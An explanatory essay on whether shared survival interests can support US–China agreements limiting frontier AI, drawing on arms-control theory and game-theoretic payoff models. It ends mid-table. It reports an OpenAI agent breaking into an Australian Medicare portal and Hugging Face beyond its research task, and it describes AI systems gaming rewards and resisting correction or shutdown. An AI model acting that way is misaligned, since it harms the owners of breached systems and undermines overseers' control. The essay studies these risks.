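# Shared national interests as a basis for international AI agreements and verification

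## What is a shared national interest, and what agreements could rest on one?

States share a national interest when each, for its own reasons, wants to bring about or prevent the same thing. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything but still signed treaties on nuclear weapons, because neither wanted a nuclear war. Some researchers now apply this idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that extreme dangers common to all can move even rival powers to cooperate, citing the history of arms control. On this view, a shared wish to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy both is enough for two governments to limit frontier AI, even if they don't like or trust each other.

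The main case is the United States and China, whose leaders discussed AI at a summit in September 2026 and are due to meet again in November. It is hard to judge whether the argument holds for them in such a short form, because it combines several separate claims and "limit" could mean anything from a telephone line to a worldwide halt.

### What a government counts as vital

A national interest is what a government treats as vital to the state, usually its survival, security, prosperity and standing. People disagree about which interests belong on the list and in what order, and the answer changes over time. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990) compares two ways of deciding. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance worked from theory, arguing that states pursue security first, ideological aims once they are safe, and material aims last. Stephen Krasner worked from the historical record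 because he thought the dominant theory could explain little about what states want beyond sovereignty and intact borders.

Both methods leave survival on the list, so arguments for AI agreements tend to start there. They appeal to a minimal shared interest, meaning an interest in avoiding an outcome that every party ranks at or near the bottom, whatever else it values. Two governments that disagree about democracy, trade and Taiwan can still each rank their own destruction last.

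Stein describes an extreme version of such a ranking, in which a state compares its options on survival alone and considers wealth and influence only to break ties. He calls these preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by the first letter before the second. Putting survival first can be sensible even when a gamble looks attractive. Stein imagines a person with five dollars who may stake one dollar at a time on a one-in-ten chance of winning 21 dollars. Each bet is favourable on average, but the chance of losing all five in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so someone who cannot afford to go broke has good reason not to play.

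### Common interests and common aversions

Stein's earlier article, *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), distinguishes wanting the same thing from wanting to avoid the same thing. The difference affects what an agreement must contain.

Stein describes a dilemma of common interests, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all of them end up with an outcome they like less than another they could have reached. For example, two rivals would both rather disarm together than keep arming. But each would most like to keep its weapons while the other gives them up, so both keep arming. An agreement can get them out of the dilemma, though they will still be tempted to cheat after signing it. They therefore have to collaborate, which for Stein means defining cheating exactly and being able to spot it at once. He gives the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles,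 as an example.

A dilemma of common aversions arises when parties prefer different outcomes but agree on at least one they want to avoid. For example, when two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, each would like to go first, but neither wants a collision. They need only coordinate, and a simple rule about who goes first is enough. Nobody has to police the rule, because a driver who breaks it gets hit. Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing.

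An AI catastrophe may not belong in the second category, because a rule against it would not necessarily enforce itself even if everyone dreads the outcome. Stein's treatment of the overgrazed common pasture shows why. No herder wants the pasture ruined, but each would rather join in ruining it than be the only one to hold back while the others graze it bare. The herders therefore face a dilemma of common interests, with all the monitoring that it requires, even though they dread the same outcome. Game theorists study such rankings under names like the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. For AI, much depends on whether a government considers any outcome, particularly being left behind, worse than a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

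Even a true common aversion does not always produce a self-enforcing agreement. Stein's exception is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets their second-best result. Either driver could do better by driving on if they were sure the other would swerve, so mutual restraint in this game needs assurances too.

States' rankings of outcomes can also change while the physical facts stay the same. States long allocated radio frequencies loosely, on a first-come, first-served basis, because no one gained when two stations interfered with each other. As the spectrum filled up, some newer states came to prefer a jammed signal to no signal, hoping the other broadcaster would give up, and they began to demand formal planning. For them, a coordination problem had become a collaboration problem.

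A government that cares only about relative gains, meaning how far it is ahead of or behind its rival, has no common interests or common aversions with that rival on which to base an agreement. Stein points out that two such governments would not regret their arms race, because neither would be falling behind.

### Agreements between enemies

The best-known case for cooperation without friendship is the economist Thomas Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in *Daedalus* in 1960). Schelling argued that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss. Both countries could lose, which gave them a reason to cooperate. Neither wanted a war that began with a false alarm or one that a third party had dragged them into, and both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage. "This common interest does not depend on trust and good faith," he wrote,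 noting that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. He suspected that pretending to trust each other would get in the way, because it takes a clear head to recognize interests shared with an enemy.

Schelling and Morton Halperin turned the idea into a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control*, in 1961. Michael Krepon quotes their three aims for arms control in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019): avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. None of these aims requires fewer weapons, and Schelling and Halperin thought an agreement might allow more weapons of some types if that made a surprise attack less tempting.

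Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that Schelling and Halperin's claim was new because it held that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where common sense suggested their conflict would be sharpest. Even the most hardened cold warriors already granted that the two sides could negotiate about something. The corresponding claim about AI is that rivals have reason to cooperate over the most powerful systems, which they are racing to build.

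Jervis also argues that the idea fits best when the danger of war comes from two wary states' fear of each other. When one of them is bent on expansion, the other may do better to threaten than to reassure, and good military policy will often conflict with the aims of arms control. Some common ground survives even then. The enemies in the Second World War, for example, refrained from using poison gas throughout, but a treaty on frontier AI would need more common ground than that.

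### A ladder of agreements

The agreements that governments and researchers discuss differ greatly in what they require, so it helps to order them from least to most demanding.

| Agreement | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Staff a line to the rival government, and use it when an AI system causes harm across a border or seems about to |
| Exchange of testing methods | Tell rivals how it tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, without handing over the systems |
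| Ban on particular uses | Give up certain uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, while development goes on |
| Verified limits on training | Keep the training of new systems below an agreed ceiling, and let others check |
| Moratorium | Halt a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold, and let others check |

The agreements are ordered by how much a state gives up, not by how easily others can check compliance. The training runs that concern Baker and colleagues occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, whereas a forbidden use might be only a piece of software on a secret military network.

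The top two rungs, a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system and a moratorium, are easy to confuse, but only the moratorium requires developers to stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that even a ceiling below current practice would not pause progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. On Stein's reading, most arms control agreements have been agreements to escalate in a controlled way, so such a ceiling has plenty of precedent.

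The ladder metaphor also implies that each measure is there to help a state reach the next. Schelling disliked this way of thinking about arms control because people who defended limited measures as steps towards total disarmament seldom asked whether a given measure made war less likely. A hotline, for example, may be worth having even if no moratorium follows.

Stein's distinction fits the two ends of the ladder fairly well. The hotline resembles the rule at the crossing, because a government that ignores the phone during an emergency mostly hurts itself. Limits on training resemble the SALT agreements, because a state that secretly broke them could gain an advantage while its rivals kept their word. The upper rungs therefore depend on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Baker and colleagues add that one-sided restraint can be unattractive because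 the state that holds back falls behind and, if a careless rival can cause the disaster alone, the world is hardly any safer.

In 1960, Schelling had one example of restraint without inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time, with no treaty and no right to inspect each other's territory. He attributed this partly to each side's expectation that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He admitted that nobody could rule out the tests that were easiest to hide. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so an informal halt can begin without verification but may not last.

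### Who leads, and by how much

How much a state would lose from a ceiling or a halt depends partly on its position when the limit takes effect. The United States leads in AI capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Finke, writing in July 2026, assumes that the United States remains about seven months ahead. The seven-month figure is best read as an average over several years, not a measurement of the current gap.

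Other measures suggest a closer race. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. That lead in test scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. That comparison doesn't separate models by country, so it can't be used to update the seven-month figure.

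Even a gap stated in months depends on how it is measured. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model will usually fall between two American ones in ability. Measuring from the weaker American model, which came out earlier, makes the gap look too long, while measuring from the stronger one makes it look too short. The commentator prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends.

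Even a small lead in AI makes it harder to claim that countries share an interest. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a school of thought that sees arms control as a way to secure an advantage. In this view, trustworthy states should use it to keep weapons technology from dangerous ones. A Chinese official who suspected Washington of thinking this way could read any freeze as a plan to make the American lead permanent. A signed agreement would not prove that the parties had a common interest either, since a state may sign simply because the terms favour it.

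### The argument in six premises

With these pieces in place, the argument for an agreement among rivals runs as follows.

1. Each state ranks its own survival above primacy, that is, above being the most powerful.
2. Unrestrained frontier AI threatens the survival of all of them.
3. Governments believe this.
4. Each state would hold back if the others did.
5. States can check compliance at a price they can bear.
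6. The parties can agree on terms.

If all six are true, rivals can limit frontier AI together and need not trust each other to do it.

The first premise is less secure than it sounds. Stein recalls that President Kennedy risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, although those missiles would probably not have changed the military balance. According to an estimate that Finke cites, Kennedy thought the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. He could have taken that risk while still valuing survival above prestige because, according to Stein, he believed that giving way would lead to war later. If a government believes that falling behind is fatal, it will see primacy as necessary for survival, and putting survival first will not stop it from running terrible risks.

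Stein adds a psychological reason for worry. In experiments, most people choose a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000. When the same amounts are losses, most prefer an 80 percent chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. Stein interprets Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as this kind of gamble. Japan's leaders faced an oil embargo and pressure to give up their conquests, and they chose a war that they knew the United States would win if it fully mobilised. A state that believes it is certain to lose the AI race might gamble in the same way.

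Governments act on what they believe, so the third premise affects whether they sign a treaty. They will not sign one over a real danger that they dismiss, but they might sign one over an imaginary danger that they fear. Whether an agreement would be worth having depends on the truth of the second premise, which covers dangers such as loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

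The fourth premise does not follow from the first three, because a government may accept that frontier AI is deadly if handled carelessly but think that it would handle it carefully. It would then want its rivals to stop but see no reason to stop itself.

The last two premises concern practice. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing, but many of the technologies they rely on do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. On the terms of an agreement, Schelling noticed that the more narrowly negotiators define a measure, the more plainly it favours one side. He thought large packages might be easier to balance because their biases partly cancel out. That is mildly encouraging for ambitious agreements, provided states can get as far as negotiating them.

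A weak premise undermines the most demanding agreements far more than the least demanding ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises has a 90 percent chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all six are true is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. A moratorium requires all six to hold at close to full strength. A hotline requires only that governments think an accident or a misunderstanding is possible and agree on who answers the phone. They can do both even while they race each other and doubt that AI threatens anyone's survival.

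The premises are not really independent, however, because how much inspection a government will tolerate depends on how frightened it is. Finke argues that states accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a then unprecedented degree of outside control, because they were convinced that nuclear war would be intolerable. A government with the same conviction about AI might well accept inspections that it now refuses.

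## Which AI dangers threaten rival states alike?

The case for an agreement between rivals depends on a danger that threatens all of them. People who worry about frontier AI usually have at least four dangers in mind: AI systems could escape human control, terrorists or criminals could use them in an attack, they could help start a war by accident, or they could allow one country to dominate the others. Governments have reason to fear all four, but not all of them give rivals a reason to cooperate. A state has little reason to cooperate against a danger if it can protect itself alone or would profit from the harm to its rival.

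| Danger | Who suffers | Can a state protect itself alone? | Could a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over superhuman AI | Everyone, including the people who built it | No, if another country's developers can cause it | No |
| Attack by a non-state group | Depends on the weapon, though a contagious disease could reach everyone | Partly | Hardly from a pandemic, but possibly from a cyberattack |
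| Accidental war | Both sides and many bystanders | Partly | Not from the war, but possibly from the other side's fear of it |
| Domination by the rival | The loser | Perhaps, by keeping up or strengthening its defences | Yes |

### Losing control

The worst version of this danger involves superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how it could go wrong. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for certain behaviour, but the reward only approximates what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal a system's goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction even if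 it weren't hostile to anyone, because power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and it could achieve hardly any if someone switched it off.

If such a system escaped control, it would matter little which country had built it. "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI [artificial superintelligence]," Rendall and colleagues write. A state couldn't protect itself just by being careful, because when several parties can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match highly competent people at most mental tasks. Probably very few of those projects could pay for a frontier system today, which would make the number of governments that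 must agree more manageable.

This danger is closer than the others to what Stein calls a common aversion, but only in its extreme form. A smaller failure confined to one country, such as an AI system wrecking that country's power grid, could benefit a rival state.

People could also lose control of their institutions gradually, without any AI system going rogue. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among several catastrophic risks. Each system does what its user intends, but competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions until their institutions no longer respond to human control. Rival states have a harder time agreeing to prevent this, because each step gives the state that takes it an advantage.

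Nobody knows how likely these dangers are. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI system can seek power without getting it. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The second premise, that unrestrained frontier AI threatens every state's survival, is therefore a believable claim about risk but an unproven forecast. American and Chinese leaders have both expressed concern about loss of control, according to a collection of public statements cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

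### The break-in at an Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines in an internal test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent first failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company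 told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". In July, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes another case of improper access in New South Wales, which OpenAI reported to the state government within 48 hours. Australia now intends to make AI companies report immediately when a model acts out of control.

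These incidents are good evidence that harm crosses borders. Australia had neither built the agent nor asked for it, and greater care by Australian developers would not have prevented the break-in. Better security on an ageing website might have prevented it, so the case doesn't show that states can't protect themselves on their own.

Incidents like the hacking of a Medicare web portal by an OpenAI agent are poor evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, deleted data or kept its access. The agent was looking for the answer to a research question, and getting past an old portal's defences is far easier than defeating every human attempt to shut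 a system down. The episode does suggest that a developer can take almost two months to notice what its own system has done.

Australia is also an American ally, and its prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive. A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent on its servers would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or espionage, and a hotline could help it find out.

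### Attacks by terrorists and criminals

Some experts consider small groups a greater danger than rogue AI or rival powers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the main threat from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects AI to make cyber warfare and developing biological weapons much easier.

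Rivals have a strong common interest in preventing an engineered pandemic, since a contagious disease would be hard to keep inside one country. Their interests in stopping cybercrime are more mixed. A gang that robs only American banks does China little harm, so Beijing might be slow to arrest its members.

States can do a lot to protect themselves, such as stockpiling vaccines and fixing weaknesses in their software. But they can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a system that helps attackers, so they still have something to gain from cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a modest precedent, the agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrencies.

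An attack of this kind could be horrific without threatening the survival of any state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people, a little over one percent of humanity. The Soviet Union lost a far larger share of its population in the Second World War, and its government emerged more powerful. Terrorism gives rivals a good reason to share warnings and agree on safeguards, but a weaker reason to stop developing AI.

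### A war that neither side wants

Schelling based his case for arms control on the wish to avoid an accidental war, and AI makes that wish more pressing. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that is falling behind might even let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow the recent assurances that people will keep control of that decision.

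AI could also mislead rival governments about their relative strength, so that both go to war expecting to win. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capabilities. A secret cyberattack might also have disabled one side's weapons before a confrontation began.

Fearon is less worried about nuclear war. He argues that even AGI would not allow a country to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a single attack. The attacker could never rehearse such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect critical systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, replies in effect that a leader who believes the other side is about to neutralise their country's weapons may attack first, even if that belief is mistaken.

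Neither side would gain from the war, but each might gain from the other's fear of it, because a frightened opponent is more likely to back down. Each would also like AI that could find the other's submarines, even though this would make its rival more nervous and more dangerous. Both sides therefore share an interest in avoiding the war, but this competes with their wish for military advantage. The shared interest could support agreements on how states use AI and how they communicate in a crisis, without restricting most AI development.

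### Domination by the rival

The danger that one state will use AI to dominate others divides rivals, because a state that hopes to win does not want to eliminate a danger that could bring it victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so great that whoever holds it can take control over everyone else. President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, appears to refer to something similar.

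Fear of being dominated by a rival also makes the shared dangers worse. It could lead a normally responsible developer to skip safety tests, or a government to attack before its rival's system is ready. Such a preventive war would be deliberate, so a hotline for clearing up misunderstandings would not prevent it.

It is far from clear that AI could give any country a decisive advantage. Spies might steal the leader's methods, which would make any lead temporary. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a country that fell behind could lose wealth and influence but still be too dangerous to invade. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on this possibility. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win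 the race or to slow it down. If every state did this successfully, they would fear one another less, even without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, comparing the exercise to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

### Whose survival?

The argument's first premise is that each state values its own survival more than being the most powerful. "The state" could mean its population, its institutions, its ruling party or its leader. The distinction would not matter if superintelligence killed everyone, but it would if a rival dominated the state, because most of the population might survive while the government fell and the leader went to prison.

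Japan's surrender in 1945 shows how far these interests can diverge. By 9 August, the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan. Three of the six men who directed Japan's war effort wanted to surrender on the single condition that the imperial throne survived. The other three also demanded that Japan disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals, and that the Allies keep any occupation to a minimum. Emperor Hirohito had to break the tie.

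Even the three who favoured peace put a condition about the throne ahead of an immediate end to the bombing. They may have been sincere, since many Japanese officials could not imagine the nation without the throne. Rulers often believe their country's survival depends on their own system, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are protecting the country or the system.

A similar choice could arise over AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, while holding back carries a 30 percent chance that a rival will take over and remove the government but spare the population. Someone who only wants to stay alive should hold back, because they would survive a takeover. A leader who considers losing power as bad as death would do better to race, because racing offers an 80 percent chance of avoiding both, compared with 70 percent for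 holding back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give a similar warning in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

Leaders may also want things from AI that their citizens do not. Superintelligence could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on it might empower dictators within the United States. Citizens of the country that developed it first would then have reason to fear their own government's success.

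An appeal to shared survival is strongest when the danger would kill the leaders it is meant to persuade. Losing control of AI meets that condition better than a pandemic, which leaders might survive in office, but the appeal works only if they believe that losing control could kill them.

### The realist objection

Realists in international relations hold that states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that survival is the primary goal of every great power, and that fear for survival drives states to compete even when none of them wants a fight. States can't be sure of one another's intentions, which can also change, so he concludes that the safest course is to become as powerful as possible.

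Joseph Grieco makes a related argument about relative gains in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He expresses a state's satisfaction with an outcome as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extinction gives both states −100. The gap between them is zero, so U is −100 however much a state cares about the gap. Now suppose that domination gives the loser −50 and the winner +50. If k is 1, the loser's U is −50 − 100 = −150, which is worse than extinction. With these numbers, any state whose k is above one half would rather risk everyone's destruction than be certain of losing to its rival. Concern for relative gains gives no state a reason to want a shared catastrophe, but it can make losing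 to a rival seem worse than one.

Rendall and colleagues answer that racing is a poor way to seek security because it carries three risks. The first is that the rival may win, since at most one side can. The second is that the race may provoke a war. Realists have long worried about both. The third is that nobody remains in control, because a race leaves less time for safety research, diverts money from it, encourages secrecy and tempts developers to loosen restraints. They observe that the usual reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble realists' reasons for expecting states to do so. A realist who ignores this possibility may be helping to arm the most dangerous rival, the AI itself.

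Others think racing is the way to stay safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the United States time to slow down and work on safety when it mattered most, and that it could then use its strength to establish international safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

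The paper's reply is a stronger argument against racing than for holding back alone. Mearsheimer could accept that all three risks are real and still say that a state has to run them if its rival will not stop, which is why he calls the situation a tragedy. The paper answers that China doesn't obviously behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and that American talk of a race could push it into one. This gives Washington a good reason not to provoke Beijing, but it hardly guarantees that China will not race. Each state's best choice depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes and whether it can tell what the other is doing.

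### Safety work that rivals could share

If no state wants its rival to lose control of its AI systems, each has a reason to help the other keep control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states should share methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

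That precedent is encouraging but narrow. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises research by Jeffrey Ding, according to which sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Sharing a new AI safety technique might also strengthen a rival, because some techniques can improve a model's performance as well as its safety. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, can do both.

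Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety work rivals could do together without too much risk. They consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or allow sabotage. They judge two of the four areas they examine to be easier to cooperate on than the others.

Rival states could cooperate on verification research. Checking a claim usually requires less information than investigating a system from scratch. For example, a method that confirms how much computing power a developer used probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model. Working together could also help both sides trust the result. The main risks are that the work could reveal details of sensitive hardware, or that one side could hide a flaw in the method and use it later to fake compliance. One proposed safeguard is to develop the tools in public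 and pay people to find such flaws.

Rival states can also cooperate on writing shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident or rules for when a company should report one. This mostly means writing down what everyone already knows, so it reveals little to a rival. States can still try to shape standards to suit their own companies, but that problem is familiar and less alarming than sabotage.

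Shared infrastructure is harder because a partner could tamper with the computers, and researchers could use them to build dangerous systems. Joint testing is harder too, because testers need techniques for drawing out the most a model can do, which a rival could use to make its own models more capable. A realistic test of cyberattack skills may also require secret knowledge of a country's defences.

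Bucknall and colleagues present these as judgements about risk. They do not measure how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety, and the safest work to share may not be the most valuable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on their paper for its list of areas where competitors could work together. The list includes some verification methods and risk-management standards, but also risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider more difficult. Rivals could begin with tests for false or biased answers, which reveal few secrets, but these tests would not help them detect a system that might escape control.

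## When does a shared danger make restraint the better choice for each state?

A state may lose very little by telling a rival how to keep control of its AI systems, but it could lose its lead or fall even further behind by holding back its own systems. The argument's fourth premise is that each state would accept that risk if the others did. This premise could be false even if two governments agreed completely about the danger, because each might do better by carrying on while the other stopped.

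Game theorists give every outcome a number, called a payoff, and work out what a sensible player would choose. In models of an AI race, the payoffs are assumptions, because nobody has measured how much Washington or Beijing would risk to win. The models are still useful for finding out which assumptions make restraint sensible.

### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) retell the story behind the name in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, even though they would both have done better if neither had talked.

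In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each should go for the stag if he expects the other to turn up, and otherwise settle for a rabbit, because waiting alone for a stag means going hungry. Neither gains by letting the other down, so only doubt about whether the other will turn up can keep them from cooperating.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, illustrates both games with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1 point, but a country that has them when its rival doesn't can take 2 points from the rival. Firing them is a different game because a country under attack can strike back, and firing first weakens the retaliation but doesn't prevent it.

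| One country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build weapons | 0 | −2 |
| Build weapons | 1 | −1 |
| Don't fire weapons | 0 | −5 |
| Fire weapons | −2 | −4 |

The choice to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Building beats not building in both columns, so both countries build, and each ends up with −1 when both could have had 0. The choice to fire is a stag hunt, because each country does best to attack if it expects an attack and to keep the peace otherwise. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both countries build.

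The fourth premise is therefore true if the AI race is a stag hunt and false if it is a prisoner's dilemma. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the LessWrong post, thinks nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent for AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AI think building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A state that did not build one would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

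### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Simple algebra from the LessWrong post can test Ash's figure. Suppose that winning the race with an AI system that stays under control is worth W, losing to the rival is worth −W, and a catastrophe is worth −D to each side. The winner loses control with probability p, which causes the catastrophe. If neither state builds superintelligence, each gets 0.

Suppose one state knows its rival has paused. If the state builds anyway, it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so on average it gets (1 − p)W − pD. Pausing gives it 0, so it does better to pause if (1 − p)W is smaller than pD, or equivalently if p is greater than W/(W + D).

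If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover comes at 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. For it to come at 50 percent, winning would have to be as good as the catastrophe is bad. Setting W at 10 and D at 90 gives these payoffs on either side of the crossover:

| One state's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with a 5 percent risk | 0 | −14 |
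| Build, with a 5 percent risk | 5 | −4.5 |
| Pause, with a 20 percent risk | 0 | −26 |
| Build, with a 20 percent risk | −10 | −18 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a stag hunt at 20 percent. But even at 20 percent, a state that expects its rival to build should build too. If it paused alone, it would face the same risk of catastrophe, and the rival would own the AI if it stayed under control.

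Crossing the threshold therefore makes a joint pause possible but not necessarily likely. The likelihood depends on how confident each state is that the other will pause. With these payoffs, the confidence a state needs is (1 − p)W/(pD), which is 100 percent when the risk is 10 percent, 63 percent when it is 15 percent, and 44 percent when it is 20 percent. A state that has only just crossed the threshold would have to be almost certain that its rival will pause, and inspectors could not give it that much confidence.

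How bad it is to lose to the rival doesn't affect W/(W + D), because a state can't lose to a rival that has paused. Fear of defeat therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make states harder to reassure. If the risk is 20 percent and losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the crossover stays at 10 percent, while the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause rises from 44 to 71 percent. Placing a higher value on winning, however, raises the crossover and can rule out a stable pause altogether.

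The answer therefore depends heavily on W, and people could reasonably disagree about it. One commenter on the post wrote that a powerful person might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that few government decision-makers think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may. The commenter added that someone who hopes to shape the future of the universe could value winning more than they dread extinction. For that person, the crossover would be above 50 percent.

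The author also argues that the people building these systems already take the risk seriously enough. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. These figures support the argument less than they seem to, because when D is nine times W, a state that puts the risk at exactly 10 percent would need complete confidence in its rival, and neither man decides what Washington or Beijing does.

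### A pause that still has a winner

In the LessWrong post, a joint pause means that nobody gets superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a temporary pause in which states make their systems as safe as possible. One of them still wins the race eventually. The model has five variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
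| Δ | How far the leader is ahead of the laggard | 0 |
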